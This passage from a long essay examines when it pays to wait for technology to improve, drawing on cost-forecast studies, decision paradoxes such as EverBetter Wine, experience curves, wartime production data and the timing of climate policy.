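All of these rules need a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such forecasts against historical data. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology and year, they projected the average rate of change over the previous five years forward and compared the projection with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

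They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and that later years don't undo the shock. If the price of solar panels falls less than expected this year, the best forecast for next year starts from the higher price. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of past changes, the average squared error should then grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

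The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. With five years of data, the two terms contribute equally to the squared error of a forecast five years ahead. For a forecast 20 years ahead, error in the estimated trend accounts for four fifths of the squared error.

Real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to allow for this. For their 38 years of transistor data, the adjusted formula gives a three-year forecast a typical error of a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Transistor costs fell so fast that this amounts to only about 13 months of progress. A buyer planning to wait three years for cheaper transistors could therefore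 expect to be right to within about a year, roughly two times out of three.

Solar panels fell in price much more slowly, by about 10 per cent a year from 1980, and less evenly. Projecting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test probably makes forecasts look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose on average. Farmer and Lafond could identify these technologies from the full record, but a buyer partway through could not have known which ones they would be. They also found that faster-improving technologies tend to deviate more from their trends, so forecasts are often least certain where the case for waiting looks strongest. More than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast,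 although few of the cost histories are long enough to test this well.

Expert opinion isn't obviously a better guide. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

These results come from technologies that people kept buying. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on total production to date. The two methods did about equally well, because total production of most technologies grew at a fairly steady rate. The record is therefore little help in predicting what would happen to a trend if buyers held back.

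### The end of easy gains in processor speed

For about thirty years, a programmer could make almost any program faster by waiting for a new processor. According to Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, the speed at which a single processor ran programs rose by about 50 per cent a year from 1985 to 1996, and by 41 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004. Both rates are below the 59 per cent a year implied by doubling every 18 months. If the speed a fixed sum could buy had grown by 41 per cent a year, the threshold in the Arizona paper would have been about 35 months instead of 26, and the best wait for the 41.2-month job would have been about six months instead of the year recommended in the paper.

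The trend broke around 2004 because chips could no longer get rid of the extra heat that higher speeds produced, and designers were running out of ways to make one processor do more of a program's steps at the same time. Manufacturers instead used the growing number of transistors to put several processors on one chip. Since transistor counts kept rising, someone who tracked only those would not have noticed the change.

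The break in the trend mattered most for people with long jobs in which each step depends on the one before. They had the best reason to wait, and such jobs gain little from extra processors. If a group with a ten-year simulation of this kind had decided in 2004 to wait 40 months for a machine more than four and a half times as fast, it would not have found one.

In the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, Ian Fisk, who helps run the computing centre at the foundation's Flatiron Institute, writes that scientific centres often used to retire machines after three years, because new ones might be at least four times as fast for the same electricity. Manufacturers now often sell machines with five years of support. Fast progress makes people put off buying, but it also makes those who already own a machine replace it sooner, as in Balcer and Lippman's model, because their equipment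 takes less time to fall far behind.

While processors were improving quickly, many users saw little of the benefit. Larus found that the minimum computer Microsoft recommended for Windows grew in power about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Some of the added power went to features that people wanted, such as better graphics and automatic spelling checks. But the wait calculation assumes that the task stays the same size, and a person who waited for a faster computer and then ran the latest software on it had a larger task to do.

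Specialised chips have continued to improve, though unevenly. Epoch AI reports that AI chips improved by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is close to the rate for ordinary processors in their best years.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Trends can slow or stop, so it helps to know how much a wrong forecast would matter. The group with the ten-year simulation expects computing power to double every 18 months, so it plans to wait 39.7 months. The table shows what happens if the group keeps to this plan but progress is faster or slower than expected.

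| Actual doubling time | Finish after the planned wait (months) | Best wait (months) | Best possible finish (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 51.8 | 33.5 | 50.8 |
| 18 months | 65.7 | 39.7 | 65.7 |
| 36 months | 95.6 | 43.5 | 95.4 |
| 60 months | 115.6 | 28.3 | 114.8 |
| 120 months | 135.1 | 0 | 120 |
| No further progress | 159.7 | 0 | 120 |

If progress is only half as fast as the group expected, the group finishes 30 months later than it had hoped. If it had known the true rate all along, it would have finished only a few days earlier, so almost none of the delay comes from choosing the wrong start date.

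For a 120-month job, the best wait is between 33 and 44 months if machine speed doubles every one to four years. The range is narrow because two effects of slower progress nearly cancel out. Each month of waiting brings a smaller improvement, which favours starting sooner, but machines also take longer to become fast enough for the job, which favours starting later. Whatever the rate of progress, the best wait is never longer than N/e, where N is the time the job would take today. This limit is about 37 per cent of N, or 44 months for this job.

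The plan does worse than starting immediately only if the true doubling time is longer than about 68 months. In the worst case, progress stops on the day the group begins to wait, so the wait gains nothing and the group finishes after about 160 months instead of 120. If the only possibilities were an 18-month doubling time and an immediate, permanent stop, the plan would still finish earlier on average as long as the chance of a stop was below 58 per cent.

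Smaller jobs leave less room for error in the forecast. If the doubling time is 36 months instead of 18, waiting a year delays the 41.2-month job by three and a half months instead of bringing it forward. When a job is close to the threshold, a modest error can turn a small gain into a small loss.

The group can also limit its losses by checking the trend while it waits. It can stop waiting on any day, but it can't recover its budget once it has spent it on a machine. The same asymmetry gives an option its value. At each review, the group can update its estimate of the growth time and start if the job would take less than that. If progress stops at the outset and the group realises this after a year, it finishes after 132 months, compared with 160 if it keeps to its original start date. If progress continues for a year and then stops, and the group notices six months later, it finishes after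 about 94 months instead of 115.

When a price stops falling, it is hard to tell whether the trend has ended or only paused. Farmer and Lafond's figures give a rough idea of how much weight to give a single bad year. If yearly changes follow a normal distribution, the cost of transistors had only about a 2 per cent chance of not falling in a given year, compared with about 25 per cent for solar panels. A year without a fall was therefore strong evidence of a change in the trend for transistors, but very weak evidence of one for solar panels.

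Epoch AI's figures for AI chips show how much time a group can lose by giving up on waiting too soon. Suppose a group reviewed its plans in mid-2024, saw that performance per dollar had been growing at only 6 per cent a year, and started a ten-year simulation at once. If it had waited one more year, the same money would have bought a machine about twice as fast, and the simulation would have finished after 72 months instead of 120. Waiting another six months to be sure of a trend delays the result by at most six months. But a group that does this at every review can still lose years, so it should decide beforehand how long it will wait without much improvement.

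## When improvement never ends and no date is best

Even someone with a perfect forecast can wait too long. In a 1983 article, the philosopher John Pollock asked when we should drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" (Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013, reproduces the passage). Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever.

Suppose a bottle of wine gets better every day, neither it nor its owner will ever perish, and the owner cares only about how good the wine is when she drinks it. Whatever day she picks, the wine would be better a day later. If she compares drinking it today with drinking it tomorrow and always takes the better option, she will never drink it. That is the worst possible outcome, since drinking it on any day is better than never drinking it.

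Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, presents the same difficulty as a dilemma for altruists who want to do as much good as possible. As Clark (2012) sets it out in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, a donor puts money into a trust that, when it closes, will pay out to an organisation fighting famine and poverty. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, the world lasts for ever, and more money always relieves more misery. The argument also depends on relief counting the same whenever it comes. Given these premises, for any closing date there is a later one that would help more people, but a trust that never closes helps nobody.

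### Why the wait calculation has an answer

This puzzle doesn't arise in the wait calculation, because time spent waiting counts against the time saved. Even an infinitely fast computer could save the group with the ten-year simulation only 120 months of work, so if they waited longer than that, they would finish later than if they had started immediately.

Now suppose the group doesn't mind when it gets an answer and wants only the largest simulation its budget can buy. If the trend holds, waiting another month will always allow a larger simulation, so no start date is best.

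### Discounting and the risk of losing the chance

The obvious remedy is to make later benefits count for less. Let quality grow at a rate g, let r be the discount rate, and let h be the hazard rate, the yearly chance of losing the opportunity altogether. If all three stay constant, the expected value today of a plan to act after t years is

Q·e^((g − r − h)t)

where Q is the value of acting now. If g is less than r + h, this falls with every year of delay, so it is best to act at once. If g is greater, it rises for ever and no date is best. If the two are equal, every date is equally good. *The Philanthropist’s Paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the version without a hazard rate: a donor who discounts future happiness should compare that discount rate with the growth of the money.

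Suppose a wine improves by 10 per cent a year, its owner discounts at 3 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance each year that she will lose the bottle. Each year of delay adds about 3 per cent to the expected value, however long she has already waited. A plan to drink the wine in a hundred years is worth 20 times as much as drinking it now, because the wine would be about 22,000 times better, which outweighs both the discounting and the 98 per cent chance that the bottle will be gone. But an owner who repeats this reasoning every year will never drink the wine, and on average she will lose the bottle after 25 years.

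Discounting and risk therefore determine a best date only when they are large enough. The owner could raise her discount rate until drinking came out as the best choice, but she would be choosing the rate to fit the answer she wanted.

Slowing growth helps more. Suppose the wine gains the same amount every year, equal to a tenth of its quality today. It still improves for ever and without limit, but each gain is a smaller percentage of the quality it has already reached. After 4.3 years the growth rate has fallen to 7 per cent, which equals r + h, and the owner should drink the wine. Any growth rate that starts above r + h and keeps falling until it is below r + h gives a definite date. So when there is some discounting or risk, endless improvement creates the puzzle only if the percentage rate stays above r + h, and no real wine, fund or computer could improve that fast for ever.

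A finite life can also set a date, because the risk of dying rises with age. Suppose an owner is 60, and her chance of dying within a year is 1 per cent and doubles every eight years. If death is the only risk to her plan, the wine still improves by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, she should wait until that chance reaches 7 per cent, when she is about 82. A trust can outlive its founder, so its deadline may be much further away. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* points out that the stars will eventually burn out and that the money has to be spent while there are still people to help, but concedes that this may not be a very satisfactory answer.

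### Settling for good enough

Clark's answer is satisficing, an economics term for choosing an option that is good enough even if it is not the best. People usually satisfice because comparing every option takes too much effort, or because the options are too different to compare. Neither reason applies to Landesman's trust, where a later date is clearly better. Clark still defends satisficing here, arguing that no best date exists and that the trust will do no good at all without some other standard.

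The simplest version would close the trust on the first satisfactory date. Clark prefers to wait until it has enough money to end famine and poverty. If the fund grows at 5 per cent a year, the cost of ending poverty grows at 3 per cent, and the fund starts with a ten-thousandth of that cost, the trust will pay out after about 460 years. Clark accepts that the money could keep growing and do more good, but thinks it defensible to stop once the trust has achieved its purpose.

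The wine has no such purpose to determine when its owner should stop waiting. Pollock doesn't specify whether its quality has a ceiling, and how much she gives up by settling depends on this. If the wine improves for ever but approaches a ceiling, she can wait until it is within 1 per cent of that ceiling and lose almost nothing. If there is no ceiling, some later glass would be ten times better than any she settles for. But that is true of every date, so it can't show that choosing one is irrational.

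Pollock later came to doubt the idea of a best choice. In *Against Optimality*, he considers an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices, and could do so using fewer resources at the first. The plan to visit the first office seems best, but a plan to visit the second and then recharge the battery is worth more. Adding the recharge to the original plan beats that in turn. Since someone can nearly always construct a better plan by adding an unrelated benefit, Pollock concluded that rational planners should adopt good plans and improve them as better ones turn up, rather than look for optimal ones. This is sensible advice for a robot, but it doesn't help with the wine, which can't be improved after someone drinks it.

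Committing to a date in advance at least ensures that the owner drinks, but it doesn't tell her which date to choose, and she may regret her choice when the day comes. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* illustrates this with a donor who cares only about people alive at the time he decides. Suppose his money grows at 2 per cent a year, and a hundredth of the people alive today die each year, until none are left after a century. These deaths act as a rising hazard rate, removing 1 per cent of the remaining group a year at first and 2 per cent a year after 50 years, so the best time to give is 50 years from now.

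When that day arrives, however, he cares about everyone then alive, including those born since his first decision. If they too will die off over a century, by the same calculation he should wait another 50 years. Unless he legally binds himself now, he may keep postponing until everyone he originally wanted to help is dead. If he does bind himself, he will later regret it. His date moves because he cares about a different group of people each time he recalculates, even though the trend has held and his arithmetic is correct.

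### Delays that are each reasonable

Philosophers call this kind of difficulty a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of decisions serves a person's concerns badly even though each decision seems to serve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), by Chrisoula Andreou, describes several causes and gives the example of Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he prefers to move up. After a thousand weeks he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stayed at zero.

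The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. The wine owner's preferences are consistent, since she prefers every later date to every earlier one, and any date to never drinking the wine. Her problem is that the dates, unlike his settings, have no end.

Ordinary procrastination can resemble the self-torturer's case. A student with three years to write a thesis can take one more day off with no noticeable difference to the result, but after a thousand days off there may be no thesis. Tenenbaum and Raffman propose to solve Quinn's puzzle using what they call vague projects, which are not completed at any definite moment. If living without serious pain is such a project, no single step up the dial ruins it, but a man who takes every step fails at it. He can then have good reason to stop somewhere, even if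 he can't show that the next setting would be worse. The same reasoning would let the wine owner choose a day to stop waiting, even though no calculation identifies that day as the best.

Procrastination can also come from impatience. Andreou's entry describes a person who plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers one more small treat first. Suppose she divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of years until she receives it. Ten years before the treat, a treat worth 60 counts for 5.5, while savings that will be worth 100 a year after the treat count for 8.3. When the treat is at hand, it counts for 60 and the savings for only 50, so her preference reverses. A constant discount rate never produces this reversal. Committing in advance helps the saver keep to the plan she originally preferred, whereas the wine owner has to commit to a date she knows is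 not the best.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a wait of more than a trillion years. Their "aestivation hypothesis" is that we see no sign of alien civilisations because old ones have already claimed their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool before using them for computing. The name comes from animals that aestivate, or sleep through hot summers.

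The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT·ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures in principle, but they still need some to correct errors. Halving the temperature doubles the number of erasures possible with the same energy. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools exponentially as the universe expands. By waiting about 1.4 trillion years, a civilisation could get around 10^30 times as much computing from its energy. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would then power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

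If the cooling never ended, such a civilisation would be in the wine owner's position. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In their account it does not arise, because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Once the background has cooled to that level, waiting longer brings no gain.

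A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years corresponds to a growth time of about 20 billion years. By the rule for constant rates, the wait is also worthwhile only if the discount rate and the hazard rate total less than about one in 20 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would have removed most threats to its survival and could leave machines to guard its territory, and that minds in hibernation would not experience the delay. These are reasons to expect low rates, but they fall well short of showing that the rates could be that low.

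Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the gain from waiting is mostly illusory. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that it must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, which can absorb entropy too. A civilisation can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, using it to erase bits and putting the entropy into the cold object until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium at the start, not on the background temperature.

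On this account, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Only the difference between that matter and the background would then be left to exploit, and waiting would bring the large gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe. The civilisation could postpone even that point by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another cold object. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is crude, and that features of the real universe it leaves out might undermine both arguments. But if they are right about the physics, a civilisation with unused matter gains no extra computing by waiting, so its g is zero and any discounting or risk is a reason to start now.

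## Whether progress depends on people not waiting

The main objection to waiting is that computers, solar panels and rockets improve because people design, build and pay for them, whereas the universe will go on cooling whatever its inhabitants do. The computing power that a fixed sum buys has doubled at a fairly steady rate because engineers have kept working on the next chip and customers have kept buying the current one. A forecast that this trend will continue is partly a forecast that they will carry on as before, so it can't be a reason for them to stop.

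A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that if everyone put off buying a computer because next year's will be faster, the sales that pay for next year's would collapse. The reader thought starships might be in a worse position. Some of the technology could come from other work, such as carbon nanotube wires, which might also make a good solar sail. But nobody on Earth needs a ship that explodes nuclear bombs behind it for thrust, so that engine will exist only if someone sets out to build it.

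### From "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever we do"

Even if computers will be a hundred times as fast in ten years, it doesn't follow that this will happen no matter what people do in the meantime. Ancient philosophers knew a version of this mistake as the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

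Cicero points out that the argument works just as well without fate, provided the statement "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. The argument is therefore relevant to forecasts, because a person can reason the same way from a reliable prediction without believing that any force brings about the outcome.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He held that some facts are simple. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day, he will die on that day whatever he does. Other facts are complex, because they include the events that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, he must also sleep with a woman, and if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Chrysippus called events that are fated together "condestinate", in the English translation. A patient who is fated to recover with a doctor's help is also fated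 to call the doctor.

On this view, a computer a hundred times as fast is destined to arrive only together with the ten years of research, investment and sales that lead to it. The forecast may be correct, but it includes them all, and the computer would not exist without the sales.

Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, thought this line of reasoning careless and preferred to attack fate directly. He also said that even Apollo could foretell only those events whose causes made them necessary. That is too strict for technology, where people make useful forecasts from a trend alone, provided that people carry on as before. But he was right that causes matter, because predicting what will happen if people stop requires knowing what has driven the trend.

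### One buyer and all buyers

A single buyer's decision has almost no effect on when a faster machine arrives. The research group with the ten-year simulation can truthfully say that a better model will be on sale in 40 months whether or not it buys one today. Every other group can truthfully say the same, but each is assuming that the others will keep buying. If they all waited, the better model would not be on sale by then.

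The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because neither of the rules for waiting tells everyone to wait. The wait calculation advises delay only for jobs that would take more than 26 months. If every customer followed it, computer makers would lose the people with enormous simulations and keep everyone who wants a machine for this afternoon's work. The purchase rule sorts buyers in a similar way. The buyer in the earlier example, who gets 100 a year from a machine, should hold out for a price of 500, but under the same conditions someone who gets 400 a year from it should buy at 2,000. Sales to those with the most to gain can pay for the progress that the rest are waiting for. (This arrangement can break down if the early buyers also start hoping that somebody else will go first.)

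Starships have no such early buyers. Kennedy's formula gives everyone who wants to reach Barnard's Star the same departure date, so if everyone follows it, nobody builds anything for centuries. Kennedy wrote in the comments on Centauri Dreams that innovations are a function of the world's overall growth. If so, would-be voyagers can treat progress as independent of what they do, since the economy will grow without them. But economic growth makes ships faster only if somebody builds an engine that can use the extra power.

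Another reader argued that the best long-duration test of an interstellar engine is a flight into interstellar space. If so, the early, slow probes would help in developing the fast ones.

Some decision-makers are too large to treat progress as given. Epoch AI describes the growth in computing power at AI companies as a series of decisions in which investors pay for one expansion, see what it earns, and then consider the next. Larger expansions take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess, using spending figures from mid-2025, is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. A simple extrapolation puts a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips at about 2030, and these delays would move it to about 2035.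 The forecast may be wrong, since construction can go faster than usual. But a big investor can't wait for this trend the way a university department waits for a computer, because the trend consists of what such investors decide.

### The experience curve

The usual way to describe progress that comes from production is the experience curve, also called Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who noticed it in aeroplane manufacturing in 1936. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, use the standard form, in which unit cost is proportional to a power of cumulative production:

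c = c₁·Z^(−α)

Here Z is the number of units ever made, c₁ is the cost when Z is 1, and α measures how strongly cost responds to Z. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−α), so an α of 0.32 means cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling. Most published estimates of the fall per doubling lie between 5 and 40 per cent. Minerals and fossil fuels show almost no long-run fall in cost.

Under the formula, a buyer's effect on cost depends on how large its order is relative to the number of units already made. If the world has made only ten units of a device, an order for ten more cuts the cost by 20 per cent, but if it has made ten thousand, the same order cuts the cost by about 0.03 per cent. One government can therefore greatly reduce the cost of a young technology, while hardly any single customer can affect the cost of a mature one.

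If progress came only from production experience, it would stop if everyone waited for it. Suppose a machine costs 2,000 and its price falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. The price would reach 500 only after cumulative production had grown 74-fold, which requires people to buy machines at higher prices first. If every buyer held out for 500, the price would stay at 2,000.

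Whether progress comes from experience is hard to establish from ordinary data. Suppose that production of a device has long grown by 40 per cent a year, and that cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production then also grows by 40 per cent a year, a little under half a doubling, so cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. If cost and cumulative production are both on logarithmic scales, cost follows a straight line whether it is plotted against time or against cumulative production. An analyst could attribute the fall to the passage of time, to experience, or to both equally, and the data would fit each explanation equally well.

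The explanations differ only in what they predict would happen if production stopped growing at its usual rate. The table gives the device's cost in five years under each explanation, as a percentage of today's cost.

| Production over the next five years | Time alone | Half time, half experience | Experience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 80% a year | 58 | 51 | 44 |
| Grows 40% a year, as before | 58 | 58 | 58 |
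| Stays at today's level | 58 | 66 | 75 |
| Stops | 58 | 76 | 100 |

The historical record covers only growth at 40 per cent, where all three explanations agree. They differ most in the bottom row, which is the row that matters for whether everybody can wait without slowing progress.

On the same figures, one purchase can reduce later costs too little to matter to the buyer, yet save a meaningful amount across all buyers. If the world has made a million devices and experience explains the whole fall in cost, one extra device makes the next about 0.00003 per cent cheaper. That saving applies to all 400,000 devices made the following year, and the total is about 12 per cent of what the buyer paid.

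### When low prices cause the production

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, the economist William Nordhaus (2014) criticises most models of climate policy for treating technological change as exogenous, meaning unaffected by prices, taxes or regulation. Modellers had introduced experience curves to correct this, but he warns that the curves raise serious problems of their own.

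One of these is that cause and effect can run the other way, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Suppose a device gets about 10 per cent cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production. Suppose also that sales would grow by about 26 per cent a year at a constant price, and that each 1 per cent off the price adds about 1 per cent to sales. Production will then grow by about 40 per cent a year, and cost will fall by about 20 per cent with each doubling of production, even though making more devices has no effect on cost.

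Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate Nordhaus's model in a form that gives the size of the error. Let a be the rate at which cost falls with time alone, b the true effect of experience, d the growth of demand at a constant price, and ε the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent fall in price. The exponent that an analyst will read off the chart is then

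(a + bd)/(d + aε)

This equals b, the true effect, when a is zero. In the example, b is zero, a is 0.108, d is 0.228 and ε is 1, which gives 0.32.

A government that trusted this chart might buy devices at a high price to make them cheaper, when its purchases would not lower the price. Someone who made the opposite mistake, and attributed progress to time when it came from experience, might persuade everyone to wait for the price to fall, and their waiting would keep it from falling.

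### Evidence from wartime factories

Separating the two causes requires a period when production rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on the fighting. In 1940 there were twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 there were only three, with speed of delivery first, and price had been dropped.

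Orders also grew and then shrank, so experience did not accumulate at a steady rate. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. This suggests that cumulative production matters more than the current rate, although in a single case, progress that came with time alone would look much the same.

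The researchers therefore compared many products. If cost falls faster in months when cumulative production is growing quickly, the difference measures the effect of experience, and the fall that would occur without any growth in experience measures the effect of time. They applied this method to three datasets. One came from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives, which gave an early and a late cost for each of 523 products.

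| Data | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices paid by branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience contributed about equally to the fall in costs, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. If the same split held for the device in the earlier table, its cost after five years without any production would be 76 per cent of today's, so the people waiting would get a little over half of the fall they expected.

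The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, though the data are too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The researchers also had to estimate how much factories had produced before the war, and other plausible estimates often give time a larger share, up to about 70 per cent. Products also differed widely, and prices of the Quartermaster's supplies, such as clothing, rose over the period. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, which is not what the larger data set shows.

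A more basic difficulty is that the share of progress the study attributes to time probably overstates how much would happen if everyone waited. "Time" here covers whatever made all products cheaper regardless of how many of each a factory had made, such as ideas borrowed from other industries. Federal spending on research was growing fast during the war, and the researchers had no monthly figures that would let them separate its effect. Some of the progress they attribute to time therefore came from people working on something else. That progress would have continued if the army had stopped buying one model of lorry, but not necessarily if the whole country had waited.

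### The research behind Moore's law

Companies improve chips by spending money on research as well as by producing them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

To get this figure, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. In a working-paper version, they put the growth in chip density at a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. Since research effort rose 18-fold over the period while the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to growth fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

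Chip density followed one of the steadiest trends in the history of technology, but firms had to keep increasing their effort to sustain it. A forecaster who looked only at the chips would have missed this. If firms in 2014 had cut their effort back to its 1971 level, density would, by these figures, have grown by about 2 per cent a year and taken 36 years to double. If growth in the computing speed that a fixed sum buys had slowed to the same rate, the threshold for waiting would have risen to about 51 years, and the group with the ten-year simulation would have had no reason to delay.

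The measured increase in research effort depends on which research is counted. Much of chip companies' research has little to do with density, and when Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose only eightfold. On that measure, returning to the 1971 level of effort would have left growth at a little over 4 per cent a year. Useful ideas from other fields can't explain the apparent decline in chip researchers' productivity, because they would make those researchers seem more productive over time.

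These figures make it hard to believe that Moore's law would have continued by itself, though they don't show that every extra researcher was necessary, since rival firms may have duplicated one another's work. They are also consistent with one person's waiting having little effect on progress. In 1971 Intel, which later became the best-known chipmaker, accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the research spending in the data, and an ordinary customer contributed far less through the price of one computer.

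### When to cut emissions

Climate policy is the largest practical test of the objection, because the governments deciding whether to wait or act together control most of the world's demand for energy. In a 1996 article in *Nature*, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued that the world could stabilise carbon dioxide at a given concentration more cheaply by making more of the cuts later, partly because low-carbon technology would be cheaper by then. They did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime. Michael Grubb and colleagues replied that early cuts help make the technology cheap, so governments that postpone them can't count on the lower price.

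Suppose the world must cut 100 units of emissions over two periods, divided however it likes. Cutting A units in the first period costs A²/2, since the easiest cuts come first. The example ignores discounting and climate damage. If technology never improves, cuts cost the same in the second period, so the cheapest plan is to cut 50 units in each, at a total cost of 2,500.

Now suppose the same cuts cost 45 per cent less in the second period, simply because time has passed. The cheapest plan is then to cut 35 units early and 65 late, at a cost of about 1,770. This is the reasoning behind delay, and it is correct if costs fall with time alone.

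But suppose that later cuts become cheaper only because of earlier ones, by 1 per cent for every unit cut in the first period. The cheapest plan is then to cut 45 units early, which again makes later cuts 45 per cent cheaper. The best early effort is more than a quarter larger than before, even though later cuts cost the same, because the early cuts now cause the fall in cost.

If the planner makes some cuts in the first period, the two possible mistakes are of similar size. A planner who assumes that time makes technology cheaper, when early use actually does, will cut 35 units instead of 45 and pay about 7 per cent more than necessary. One who makes the opposite mistake will pay about 4 per cent too much. Leaving all the cuts until the second period is a far bigger mistake, costing 2,750 if time makes technology cheaper and 5,000 if only early use does.

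Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai analysed the general problem in 2000. They found that if progress comes from research, the prospect of better technology is a reason to postpone some cuts, though the research still has to start early. If progress comes from use, cheaper technology later is a reason to wait, but the chance to make it cheaper is a reason to act now, and either effect can be larger. In the example, learning from use lowers the best early cut from 50 units to 45. It could instead raise the best early cut above 50 if early cuts had to reach a certain scale before costs fell much.

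Models of the whole economy give mixed results on how much this matters. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, altered Nordhaus's climate model in several ways, including adding an energy sector whose technology depended on its own past. The changes generally led to substantially larger emissions cuts than Nordhaus had recommended. But Fiddaman also changed how the model handled the carbon cycle and how people in it made decisions, so technology doesn't explain all of the increase. Popp (2003), in *ENTICE*, added energy research that responds to policy to a version of the same model, and found that leaving it out overstates the cost of the best carbon tax by 8.3 per cent. That difference is real, but too small to settle whether to start now or in twenty years.

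The size of the market can matter more. Suppose that an established energy source costs 100 a unit and never gets cheaper, while a new one costs 200 and falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. The new source becomes as cheap as the old after its cumulative production has grown almost ninefold. Buyers as a group recover the extra they paid up to that point only when cumulative production reaches about 22 times its starting level. In a market too small for that, staying with the old source is cheaper. Way and colleagues found a similar threshold in a model with uncertainty and a cautious investor. The best plan puts little money into the fast-improving technology when demand is below a critical level, but can suddenly shift most of the investment to it when demand is above that level.

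In a 2022 article in *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues used experience curves to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. They concluded that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even before counting any benefit to the climate. On their account, waiting would make energy more expensive. However, the forecast assumes that increasing production causes costs to fall. If half of the decline would happen over time regardless of production, as the wartime figures suggest, a faster transition would lower costs by less than the curves imply.

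## When everyone waits for someone else

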